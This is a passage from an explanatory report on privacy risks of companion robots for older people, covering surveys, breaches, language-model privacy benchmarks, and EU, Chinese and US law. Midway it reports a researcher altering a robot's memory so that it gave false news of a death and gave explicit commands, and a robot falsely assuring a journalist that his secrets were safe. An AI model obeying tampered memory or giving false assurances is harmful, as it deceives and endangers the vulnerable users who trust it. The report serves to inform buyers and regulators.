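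The exchange also comes too late to get consent for some of the data. The robot had to record Edith's voice before it could ask its first question, and a robot that relies on face recognition would have scanned her face as well. Asking about each item can control what the robot keeps and with whom it shares it, but somebody has to agree to the listening and scanning before anyone switches the robot on.

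## Whether the data are as safe as users believe

Anyone who agrees to the listening and scanning usually has to take the maker's word for what happens to the data. Edith can tell whether the robot is patient with her and plays the right songs, but she cannot find out who can open the database that holds her profile. She may come to trust the robot for good reasons that have nothing to do with its security.

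### Worrying about a robot and wanting one anyway

Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux (2020), in *The Robot Privacy Paradox*, surveyed 480 Americans online in 2016 about how much the privacy risks of social robots concerned them, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very highly). Respondents worried most about manufacturers selling their data or protecting it badly, with an average score of 3.72. Misuse by other people, such as hacking and stalking, averaged 3.17. Physical intrusions, such as a robot damaging their belongings, averaged 2.22.

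Yet neither these worries nor trust in the manufacturer had a significant effect on whether people wanted to use a robot. Their intentions depended mainly on how useful they expected it to be and on the attitudes of people around them. Researchers call this kind of gap between privacy concerns and people's choices the **privacy paradox**.

The survey may understate the effect of privacy concerns. People with stronger concerns about physical privacy also saw fewer benefits in robots, so some of the effect of their concerns may have shown up as an effect of perceived benefits. The respondents' average age was 34, and most had no experience with social robots.

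The paradox disappeared when the same researchers described a specific robot. *Do Privacy Concerns About Social Robots Affect Use Intentions?* (Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux, 2021) reports an experiment in which 292 Americans, with an average age of 35, read about a fictional companion robot called MIMO. A randomly chosen half read that MIMO had a privacy certificate and stored data securely and locally. The others read that it was switched on by default, ran extra analyses on users' voices and had weaker security. MIMO could do the same things in both versions, but people who read the more invasive description were less willing to use it, by about two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale.

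The two results are consistent if people care about privacy but seldom get information they can act on. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux point out that real buyers probably won't see such a concise description.

For *Is it always watching?*, Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 Americans in March and April 2024. All owned a smart home device and had used an AI chatbot. Their average age was 46, and none was over 64. The researchers presented a robot with cameras, voice recognition and the ability to map a home, and led participants to believe it was a real product.

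The participants were in Anna's position rather than Edith's. About half worried about the robot's audio and video collection, but most had few or no privacy concerns about buying it for themselves. Some disliked the data collection but considered it inevitable, and one called it part of a "social contract" with technology companies. Most would also have bought the robot for an older relative. They worried more about whether the relative could use it than about the data, though a few feared it would lead an older person to reveal too much.

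The closest evidence on older users comes from a field study in Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands, where many participants trusted the carers who had helped set up their robot. Relying on a carer is a sensible way to judge a machine you don't understand, but the carer may know no more than the user about the maker's servers.

### Reassurance without protection

In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein found that feeling more in control of the release of sensitive information made people more willing to disclose it. The participants were students at a North American university, not older people. Three online surveys varied how much control the students had over the publication of their information, but not over who could then see or use it, which was the source of the danger.

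Edith's "forget it" command could have the same effect. If it deletes a remark from the robot but leaves a copy on the company's servers, she may speak more freely without being any safer from a leak there. The command would still help by stopping the robot from repeating the remark to George, but the maker should either delete every copy or tell her which ones remain.

Explanations can also change how people feel without changing the risk. In a laboratory experiment, Xu et al. (2024), in *What did you hear and what did you see?*, showed people how a robot's recognition systems worked when communication with it broke down. Explaining face recognition reduced privacy concerns and made people more accepting of the robot. Explaining both face and speech recognition raised more concern than explaining face recognition alone. A maker could therefore reduce customers' concern by explaining only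 face recognition. Older people who live with a robot may respond differently from people in a laboratory.

The robot itself may also reassure users that their data are safe. LiFO's *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών είχε 13 εκατομμύρια συνομιλίες* (2026) describes how the journalist Sean Hollister asked a robot whether it ever told anyone else what he said to it. The robot answered, "Your secrets are safe with me." Within minutes of the conversation, a security researcher had a complete transcript.

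### One company, 68,000 robots

TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that the researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from about 68,000 Eiliko robots, or about 190 per robot. These were apparently all the Eilikos in active use. Eiliko is a desktop companion made by Energize Lab, not a care product, and more than 31,000 of the exposed profiles belonged to children. But the service worked much like the companion robots for older people: conversations went to company servers, and software turned them into profiles.

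Those profiles contained names, birthdays, occupations, relationships and personality traits, stored alongside email addresses. One described a 52-year-old customer service worker called Lucy, who "has difficulty trusting family members" and felt isolated. With the profiles, a thief could find someone like Lucy without reading through the conversations, and a fraudster could find lonely people in their eighties just as easily. The conversations were also searchable, and when Azdoufal typed in "suicide", he found passages in which users had asked about death.

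Azdoufal could also change what the robot said. After he altered the memory of the reporter's Eiliko, it called the reporter Martha and claimed that the reporter's parents had died in a car accident. Some safeguards still worked, and the robot advised against getting into a stranger's car, but in a later test it gave sexually explicit commands. Azdoufal said an attacker could make similar changes to every Eiliko at once.

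For older people, this may be the more dangerous half of the problem. If a care robot had the same weakness, an attacker could have it tell Edith, in a voice she had trusted for months, that she hadn't taken her tablets when she had, or that Anna needed money urgently.

Azdoufal had found a similar weakness in robot vacuum cleaners earlier in the year. Fortune (2026) reports that the servers of the maker, DJI, treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 of them in 24 countries. He could watch live video, switch on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. DJI said that it had always encrypted the connection, but such encryption protects data only on the way to and from the server and doesn't help if the server then sends it to the wrong person.

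Gaining access to such data can take even less skill. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* describes a web page that let anyone with a Gmail account read children's conversations with Bondu's talking stuffed animals. Bondu quickly closed the page and said it had found no evidence of misuse by anyone other than the researchers who reported the problem.

In 2017, the security company IOActive reported vulnerabilities in Pepper and NAO, two robots that researchers and care staff have used with older people, and in two UBTECH robots. Fortune (2017) reports that attackers could have used such flaws to spy on owners or to take over the robots and injure people. IOActive did not report any attacks on patients, and its findings are too old to show whether the current software on Pepper and NAO is secure.

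These cases don't show how likely a leak is, because journalists report successful breaches, not failed attempts. They do show how large a single failure can be. A burglar who steals the robot from Edith's lounge gets the profiles from one care home, while a flaw in a company's servers can expose the data of all its customers at once.

### Hearing someone else's appointment

A robot can also disclose private information without an attacker, just by answering a question. Suppose Edith moves into a double room with Joan, another invented resident. Edith sees the doctor on Thursday, and Joan has her hair done on Friday. Joan asks, "When's the appointment?" and the robot replies, "On Thursday, with the doctor, about the dizziness." Joan now knows about Edith's health and may miss her own hair appointment.

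HARMONI, the research system from Paris, could make this mistake in two ways. It could mistake Edith for the speaker and open her profile. Or it could identify Joan correctly but still give the language model memories of both women, because it searches for relevant memories of everyone in view. About half of Bell and colleagues' interviewees similarly worried that a robot shared by a household would leak their information to other users.

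HARMONI addresses this danger with a privacy filter. Malécot and colleagues write that the part of the system that produces replies keeps sensitive or identifying information out of them and follows the privacy preferences users have set. They don't explain how the filter identifies sensitive information, or how someone like Edith would set her preferences.

The HARMONI paper reports no test of its privacy filter. The experiments measured how well the system recognises people, updates profiles, personalises answers and responds quickly, and what older users and specialists thought of it, but not how often a reply revealed one person's information to another. According to the abstract, the results demonstrate "ethically aligned personalization", but they don't show whether the filter works very well or hardly at all.

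If such a filter removed every mention of health, the robot could not remind Edith about the doctor. But the robot speaks aloud, so Joan could hear whatever the filter leaves in. The same sentence can be helpful or harmful depending on who is listening. Even when Edith asks about her own appointment, Joan may be sitting behind the robot, out of the camera's view. The robot could ask Edith whether it may answer now, show the answer on its screen, or say only that she has an appointment on Thursday.

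### Whether language models can judge what to share

A filter could instead leave the decision to a language model, which can take the situation into account. Two sets of tests suggest that models are better at answering questions about privacy than at protecting it.

In *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models*, Shen, Li and Li (2025) gave 16 models more than 400 scenarios set in homes, hospitals, offices and other places. Some of the models were the same one with different reasoning settings. They received structured written descriptions of the objects in a room, together with cues such as "5 people at table" or the sound of continuous speech, and did not control real robots.

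In one test, each model had a task such as cleaning and had to choose the most suitable of three actions as circumstances changed. For example, starting to clean is fine in an empty room but not during a private meeting. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, choosing correctly 59% of the time. Several models managed only 18%, below the 33% expected from guessing, partly because they favoured neutral actions over the best ones. Five people with doctoral-level education had rated the actions by American norms, so people in a care home in Seoul or Lleida might disagree with some of the ratings.

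In another test, models had to plan an entire task, such as having a robot clear a desk where it had seen someone hide a surprise present. The plans disturbed or revealed the private object in 71% to 98% of trials, depending on the model, although the paper's abstract gives the highest rate as 86%. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, always avoided the action that violated privacy when choosing from a list of three, but it violated privacy in 78% of trials when it wrote its own plan.

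The gap between identifying private information and withholding it matters to anyone assessing a care robot. A maker could truthfully say that its model identifies Edith's dizziness as something not to share with Joan, yet the robot might still tell Joan while answering her question. Shen and colleagues also found that newer models leaked no secrets on an older text-only test, but those good results did not carry over to physical situations.

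*IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect when one person's information can reveal something about others, as Edith's stories about Anna's operation do. The researchers gave eight open models 97 invented scenarios involving such things as group photos, shared calendars and meeting notes, and asked each question in five wordings. Two of the eight models also marked all the answers, including their own.

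| What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Recognise that the information belonged to several people | Six of the eight models scored above 90% |
| Name the other people it concerned | Seven of the eight scored below 74%; the best reached about 80% |
| Judge whether sharing it was appropriate | 91% to 96% for the two largest Qwen models; about 60% to 71% for the three smallest |

The high scores may reflect a tendency to refuse rather than good judgement, because the benchmark can't distinguish the two. The information always belonged to several people, and sharing it was always inappropriate, so a model that answered "yes" to every question of the first kind and "no" to every question of the last kind would have scored 100% on both. A robot that tended to refuse would keep Edith's secrets, but it might also refuse to tell the nurse that she was dizzy.

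The models did worse at naming the people involved, which is harder to fake. If a robot doesn't detect that a story is also about Anna, it has no reason to ask whether she would mind.

Stronger models have come out since both sets of tests, and they may do considerably better. But a care home that keeps its data in the building may run a smaller, older model, and size made a large difference within the Qwen family. Hussain and colleagues also tested only what models answered, not what they did when they had access to someone's data. GPT-5's results suggest that the scores could therefore be too optimistic.

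### If the company closes or is sold

A robot that relies on its maker's servers works only as long as somebody pays for them. If the company closes, Edith could lose her companion within a day, and nobody at the care home could repair the robot. Her profile might remain in the company's database, which somebody would have to delete or keep secure while the engineers who understood it were looking for other jobs.

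The database might also be one of the few valuable things the company had left. A buyer with no interest in making robots might still want health and mood records from thousands of older people. The same could happen when a successful company is sold, and Edith would have less warning because the robot would look and sound the same. She would keep confiding in it, although she had never decided to trust the new owner.

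Before signing a contract, a care home could ask the maker to state in writing how soon it would delete residents' data if it closed, whether a new owner would have to ask residents for consent again, and which functions would work without the servers. The home could also keep its own copy of anything residents would miss, such as Edith's list of songs. A robot that stores its data in the building carries less of this risk, though it would still stop receiving security updates if its maker closed.

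Public agencies have more at stake than a single household does. If ElliQ's service ended suddenly, New York would have to explain to hundreds of people who live alone why their companion robot had stopped talking.

### Checking a maker's claims

Bell and colleagues' interviewees wanted to know what data a robot collects, what the maker uses it for and who receives it, and some asked about the maker's record on security breaches. They wanted lights or sounds to show when the robot was recording, covers for its sensors, and ways to review and delete what it had stored. These would all help Edith, but most of them depend on the maker telling the truth. For example, a recording light is useful only if the robot never records while the light is off.

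Makers can also be wrong about their own products. When The Verge asked DJI about its vacuum cleaners, a spokesperson said the company had fixed the flaw the week before. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* recounts that about half an hour later, Azdoufal showed that thousands of the machines were still exposed, including the journalist's own. DJI later described two patches, but Azdoufal said other weaknesses remained.

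Some claims are easy to test with invented information, which puts no resident at risk:

| Maker's claim | What a care home can try | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The robot processes everything itself | Disconnect it from the internet and see whether it still talks and recognises people | Data that it stores and sends once it is back online |
| Users can delete what they have said | Tell it an invented fact, delete the fact, and ask about it a week later | Copies on the company's servers |
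| It keeps users' information separate | Have two staff members tell it different invented secrets, then ask for each other's | Indirect questions that nobody thought of |
| Outsiders can't get in | Ask for an independent tester's report, and for a new test after any repair | Flaws that the tester didn't find, or that a later update introduced |

A technician could strengthen the first test by recording how much data the robot sends, and where, during an ordinary week. Encryption would probably hide the contents, but a robot that supposedly keeps conversations on the device should not send large amounts of data every time someone talks to it.

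The third test takes patience, because a few successes prove little. If a robot gives nothing away in $n$ independent attempts, the highest leak rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is roughly

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 attempts without a leak, the true rate could be as high as 3%. At that rate, if Edith's robot had a chance to reveal something in each of twenty replies an afternoon, it would leak about three times every five afternoons. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the staff would need about 3,000 attempts without a leak, and only the maker or a testing laboratory could reasonably run that many. Even then, the result would apply only to questions like the ones tested.

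Finding a security flaw in a robot can take a specialist. Which?'s *Enabot Ebo Air smart robot hacking flaw found, and fixed* describes how the security laboratory Modux found a way to take over a small home robot. An attacker could have driven it around, recorded video and spoken through it without the owner noticing. The maker fixed the flaw, but an ordinary buyer would have had almost no chance of finding it because the robot would have seemed to work normally.

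Test results also go out of date because ElliQ's software changes every few weeks. A report from January may describe a rather different robot by April. Agencies and insurers that buy hundreds of robots could make independent tests a condition of the contract, ask for new tests after major updates, and publish the results for smaller buyers. Anna, who might buy only one robot, could still tell it an invented secret and ask George to try to make it reveal the secret.

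## What the law requires and leaves open

If George does get the secret out of the robot, the legal consequences depend on where Edith lives, who supplied the robot and what kind of secret it was. Suppose her profile holds four entries:

- her face embedding
- "worried", an emotion that the software inferred from her face and voice
- "These new tablets make me dizzy", which she said herself
- a recording of Anna's voice from a Sunday visit

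In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the data and the AI Act covers the software. China has rules specifically for AI companions. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the same data can have strong protection in one home and very little in another.

### Data protection in the European Union

The GDPR covers all four entries, because each relates to an identifiable person. Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. In the lounge, the controller is normally the care home. A robot maker that uses residents' conversations for its own purposes, such as improving its software, is also a controller.

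Article 5 limits personal data to what is "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose. The limit applies even if Edith has agreed to more. If the robot could identify her by asking her name, the home would have trouble explaining why it needs her face embedding.

Article 9 prohibits the use of certain sensitive data unless an exception applies. These data include "biometric data for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", which describes the embedding. An ordinary photograph doesn't count as biometric data of this kind until software processes it to identify someone. The photographs on the hydration robot in Lleida were therefore less sensitive in law than an embedding would have been.

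The most realistic exception for a companion robot's face recognition is explicit consent, which means that Edith expressly agrees to this particular use. The regulation's preamble presumes that consent is not free if people can't agree separately to different uses where separate choices would be appropriate. Consent to the all-or-nothing products that developers described to Mannheim and colleagues therefore looks weak. Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it.

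Edith's dizziness is health data, which Article 9 also protects. But the article allows people bound to secrecy to use health data for health or social care, so a nurse could put the remark in Edith's care notes without asking for consent under the GDPR. The maker couldn't rely on this exception to keep the remark for product development.

The inferred emotion is harder to classify. A single entry of "worried" is personal data but probably not health data, though months of such entries, combined into an estimate of depression, almost certainly are health data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can count as sensitive if they reveal sensitive information indirectly. The GDPR also requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". Rahimi and colleagues' model performed poorly at identifying emotions from faces, so a home would struggle to defend the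 accuracy of a file of such guesses.

Anna has her own rights over the recording of her voice. The recording becomes biometric data under Article 9 only if the software turns it into a voiceprint to identify her. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gives the example in its 2020 guidelines on video devices of a hotel that uses face recognition to spot important guests who have agreed to it. The board considers this unlawful unless every other guest whose face the system scans has also agreed. By the same reasoning, Edith's consent doesn't allow the robot to scan George.

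Before switching the robot on, the home would probably have to carry out a data protection impact assessment. Article 35 requires one when data use is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. Regulators' guidelines list sensitive data, new technology and vulnerable people, including the elderly, as signs of high risk, and two signs are usually enough to require an assessment. The home would have to describe what the robot does, explain why it is necessary, and set out the risks and safeguards. Where appropriate, it should also ask residents or their representatives for their views.

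If Edith withdraws her consent, she can have the embedding erased "without undue delay", unless another legal ground allows the home to keep it. The home must also tell anyone who received the data about the erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A "forget it" command that left the maker's copy untouched would not satisfy this right. The home may still keep records it needs for a legal claim or has a legal duty to hold.

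### Has the GDPR changed?

The GDPR has not changed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which included separate laws to simplify the AI Act and the EU's data rules. The law simplifying the AI Act has been in force since 27 July 2026, but the proposal to amend the GDPR is still under negotiation.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that talks between the institutions can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The Commission had proposed that data would not always count as personal just because someone could use them to identify a person. The member states rejected this change, which could have made it easier to argue that a profile with the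 name removed falls outside the law.

Another proposal would allow biometric verification, including by face or voice, when both the data and the means of checking them stay under the person's exclusive control, according to the legal news service Lexgo. This might cover a personal robot that compares Edith's face with an embedding stored on a card she carries. It probably wouldn't cover the lounge robot, because the home controls the database and the robot picks her out from a group.

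noyb's *AI* objects to a different part of the Council's text. The campaign group argues that companies could use almost any personal data "in the context of AI" without asking for consent. If noyb is right, a maker could more easily train its models on Edith's stories about dance bands. The text still refers to people's right to object, which noyb considers a poor substitute for consent.

### What the AI Act adds

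The AI Act regulates systems according to their use. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It does not require proof of intent.

Suppose the robot offers Edith a more expensive subscription on Sunday evenings, when her profile shows that she feels low. This exploits her low mood, but a few extra euros a month may not be significant harm. Persuading her to hand over her savings would be a much clearer case of such harm. The ban would probably not cover a robot that keeps her talking when she would otherwise have gone to bingo.

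The act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes faces and voices. It permits this for a resident like Edith but bans it in workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The lounge is also the care workers' workplace, so if the robot estimates the mood of every face in view, it may be breaking the law by including theirs, even if its makers were only interested in the residents.

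Biometric categorisation means sorting people into groups using their biometric data. The act bans systems that do this to infer race. USER-LLM R1, a research system that guesses a new user's ethnicity from a picture, could therefore be banned as a commercial product, although the act exempts systems built only for research. Estimating age or gender is not banned in the same way, but is likely to make a system "high-risk".

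High-risk systems are legal but come with extensive duties, including risk management, human oversight, record-keeping and tests of accuracy and security. Emotion recognition is on the high-risk list too. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, postponed most of these duties:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on exploiting vulnerability due to age | 2 February 2025 |
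| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as emotion recognition | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are covered only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". A maker that launches an emotion-reading robot in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for as long as it makes no significant design changes. Whether a change is significant would be harder to judge for a robot whose software changes every few weeks, as ElliQ's does. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, which could matter for a city that hands out hundreds of robots.

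The omnibus also changed the rules for robots that count as machinery. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that lawmakers wanted to avoid overlap between the AI Act and the machinery regulation, so the machinery regulation is now the main law for AI that makes a machine high-risk. This covers risks such as a wheeled robot running into Edith. The change doesn't appear to exempt the same robot's emotion recognition, which is high-risk for a different reason.

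The law firm COBALT points out that the duty to inform people was not postponed. The European Commission confirms that organisations using emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must tell the people exposed to it, and Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, says they must do so by the first exposure at the latest. Faegre Drinker (2026) adds that the EU's new code of practice on AI-generated content doesn't cover this duty, so organisations have to rely on the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

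The rule sets a deadline for telling Edith that the robot reads her face, but no schedule for reminding her. This is a weakness in her case, because the home could tell her in August and she could have forgotten by September.

### What China kept from its draft

China published its Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the official text, shows that the measures apply to services for the public that imitate how a person behaves, thinks and communicates, and that interact with users emotionally on a continuing basis. A robot that chats with Edith every afternoon and remembers her fits this description, but one that only leads tai chi probably doesn't.

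The December 2025 draft had a stronger article on older users. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) describes two main rules. Providers had to guide older people to name an emergency contact, and could not simulate an older user's relatives or specific acquaintances. The second rule would have stopped a company from giving Edith a robot that talked like her late husband.

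Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the final version of the rules. The article on older users now requires guidance on healthy use, prominent risk warnings and prompt answers to requests for help. The general rules for all users still cover emergency contacts. Providers must collect the contact's details where necessary and alert the contact when they detect a threat to someone's life.

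The ban on simulating an older user's relatives seems to have gone, since the law firm's summary mentions a ban on virtual family members only for minors. The remaining ban for adults is more general and covers encouraging emotional dependence, damaging people's real relationships, and manipulating them into unreasonable decisions. A convincing imitation of a dead husband might break that rule, but someone would have to show that it did.

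The Measures require providers to encrypt records of interactions, let users copy and delete them, and get explicit consent before passing them to third parties, unless the law provides otherwise. Providers also need separate consent to train models on sensitive information, which in China includes Edith's embedding and information about her dizziness. Separate rules on face recognition, in force since June 2025, generally require face data to stay on the device unless the person agrees otherwise.

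China also requires providers to notice when a user is in extreme distress or becoming too dependent. The software must therefore judge the user's emotional state, a practice Europe treats with suspicion. It could do this from the user's words and keep no record, but a maker that wants to store daily mood estimates can now cite this requirement as a reason for making them.

Age alone decides who gets the extra protection. Chinese law generally treats people as elderly from the age of 60, so the 59-year-old man with dementia in the New Hampshire pilot would not qualify. Dong and Wang (2026), writing about the draft, criticise the use of a single criterion for vulnerable users and argue that the rules should also consider mental state.

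### When American health privacy law applies

HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, protects health information held by certain organisations, not health information in general. It covers health plans, most healthcare providers and the companies that process billing data for them. It also covers a "business associate", a contractor that "creates, receives, maintains, or transmits protected health information" on their behalf. Whether Edith's remark about her tablets is protected therefore depends largely on who supplied the robot:

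| Who supplies the robot | Does HIPAA normally cover the maker? |
|---|---|
| Edith or Anna buys it | No |
| An ageing agency gives it away | Often not, unless the agency provides or pays for healthcare |
| A health plan or Medicaid provides it | Yes, if the maker handles health information for the plan |
| A nursing home uses it for residents' care | Usually yes, if the maker handles residents' health information |

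Where HIPAA does not apply, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can act if a maker breaks its privacy promises. Companies that keep certain personal health records must notify users of a breach. Neither rule stops a maker from collecting a detailed profile.

Some states protect faces and voices. Illinois requires a company to get a written release before it collects a voiceprint or a "scan of hand or face geometry", and lets people sue for at least $1,000 if it doesn't. The law would otherwise cover Edith's embedding, but it excludes "information captured from a patient in a health care setting", and a nursing home might argue that Edith is a patient. Anna is only visiting, so the law could protect her face better than her mother's. Anna's recorded voice would count only if the software made a voiceprint from it.

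Texas also requires consent before a company captures biometric identifiers for a commercial purpose, but only the state's attorney general can sue. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers biometric data and health information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information". It is one of the few laws that directly address a company using how often Edith talks to guess that she is depressed. The act exempts data that HIPAA protects.

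New York's and California's laws on AI companions regulate conversations more than profiles. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a personal dialogue. ElliQ appears to do all of this. The operator must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. It must also remind users, at the start of an interaction and every three hours if it continues, that they are not talking to a human. The opening reminder is required at most once a day.

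California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to CTILS, it requires companies to disclose that a companion is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. It requires reminders every three hours only for users the company knows are minors. Edith would get more reminders under New York's law, but neither law limits how long a robot may keep what she says.

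### What makers' compliance claims mean

ElliQ's website lists "HIPAA Compliance" among the reasons to trust the robot and says users' information is "always safe and protected". The page doesn't explain when HIPAA applies. It names the health plan MetroPlus as a partner, and the company may well have a legal duty to comply with HIPAA for that plan's members. But HIPAA probably gives someone who pays $40 a month herself no rights against the company, even if the company follows the law's rules.

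The US health department doesn't certify companies as HIPAA-compliant, so the word "HIPAA" on a website proves little, and a buyer should ask for the contract or audit behind the claim. In 2023 the FTC alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, had displayed a HIPAA seal although no government agency had reviewed its practices. That case is not evidence against ElliQ.

Even full compliance with HIPAA wouldn't make information "always safe". The law requires reasonable safeguards and notice of breaches, and the notice requirement would hardly be needed if compliance prevented every breach.

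A European robot maker has duties under the GDPR if conversations reach its servers and it uses them for its own purposes, regardless of its sales contract. One director told Mannheim and colleagues that buyers take responsibility once they connect his robots to the internet. That is true only if the maker never receives the data and the care home decides how to use them.

### Inferences that fall between the rules

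If the software infers from Edith's voice that she is worried and records this in her profile, the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition apply. They probably don't apply if a language model infers it only from a transcript, because the words themselves are not biometric data. The profile entry would look the same in either case, and it could do the same damage if Joan or an insurer saw it.

The depression model tested with Hyodol users raises a similar problem, since it relied mainly on data on pats, chats, quizzes and meals. The GDPR would treat its results as health data. Edith could ask to see them and have them corrected, but she would first have to suspect that they existed.

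### Bystanders at home

George and Anna have stronger rights in a European care home than in Edith's own flat. The GDPR doesn't apply to individuals who use data for a "purely personal or household activity". If Anna buys the robot for her mother, the two of them may have no duty to tell visitors anything. The maker still has duties for the data on its servers, but it has no easy way to inform a visiting neighbour.

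The AI Act has a similar gap. The duty to tell people about emotion recognition falls on the organisation using the system, and the act excludes personal, non-professional use. AI companion laws in China, New York and California mostly protect "users", not other people in the room. California prohibits recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, but guests can complain only if they know about the microphone.

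### What Anna may read

The GDPR gives Edith a right to see her data but doesn't settle who may use that right for her if she loses capacity. That depends on national guardianship laws, which differ. HIPAA is clearer but gives relatives more access. If Anna has legal authority to make her mother's healthcare decisions, the care home must generally give her the same access to related health records as Edith. It can refuse if it reasonably believes that Anna is abusing or neglecting her mother. Whoever can sign for Edith therefore tends to be able to read her records too, although a careful home would keep the two permissions separate.

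The differences between countries grow after Edith's death, because the GDPR does not cover dead people's data and leaves the matter to member states. In Spain, relatives can ask for access to a dead person's data unless that person expressly prohibited it or another law does. If Edith lived in Barcelona and had not forbidden it, Anna could ask for the data from all her afternoons in the lounge.

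### Who would enforce the rules

Penalties vary widely. Fines under the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* puts the maximum under the Interim Measures at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and only where a violation harms someone's life or health. That is roughly the price of one Navel robot, although breaches of China's general data protection law can cost far more.

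A large maximum fine has little effect if nobody reports the violation. Edith may not remember what she agreed to, and George may not know that the robot has a file on him. In Europe, they can complain to a regulator for free, and in some cases an organisation such as noyb can do it for them. In the US, they can complain to the government about a HIPAA violation but can't sue under HIPAA itself. Illinois is unusual in letting people sue over a face scan without showing any further harm.

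European regulators can demand to see a care home's impact assessment, but the home doesn't have to publish it. Anna could ask for a copy before her mother moves in, but the home could refuse. She would then have to decide whether to trust the home with the robot without having seen the assessment.
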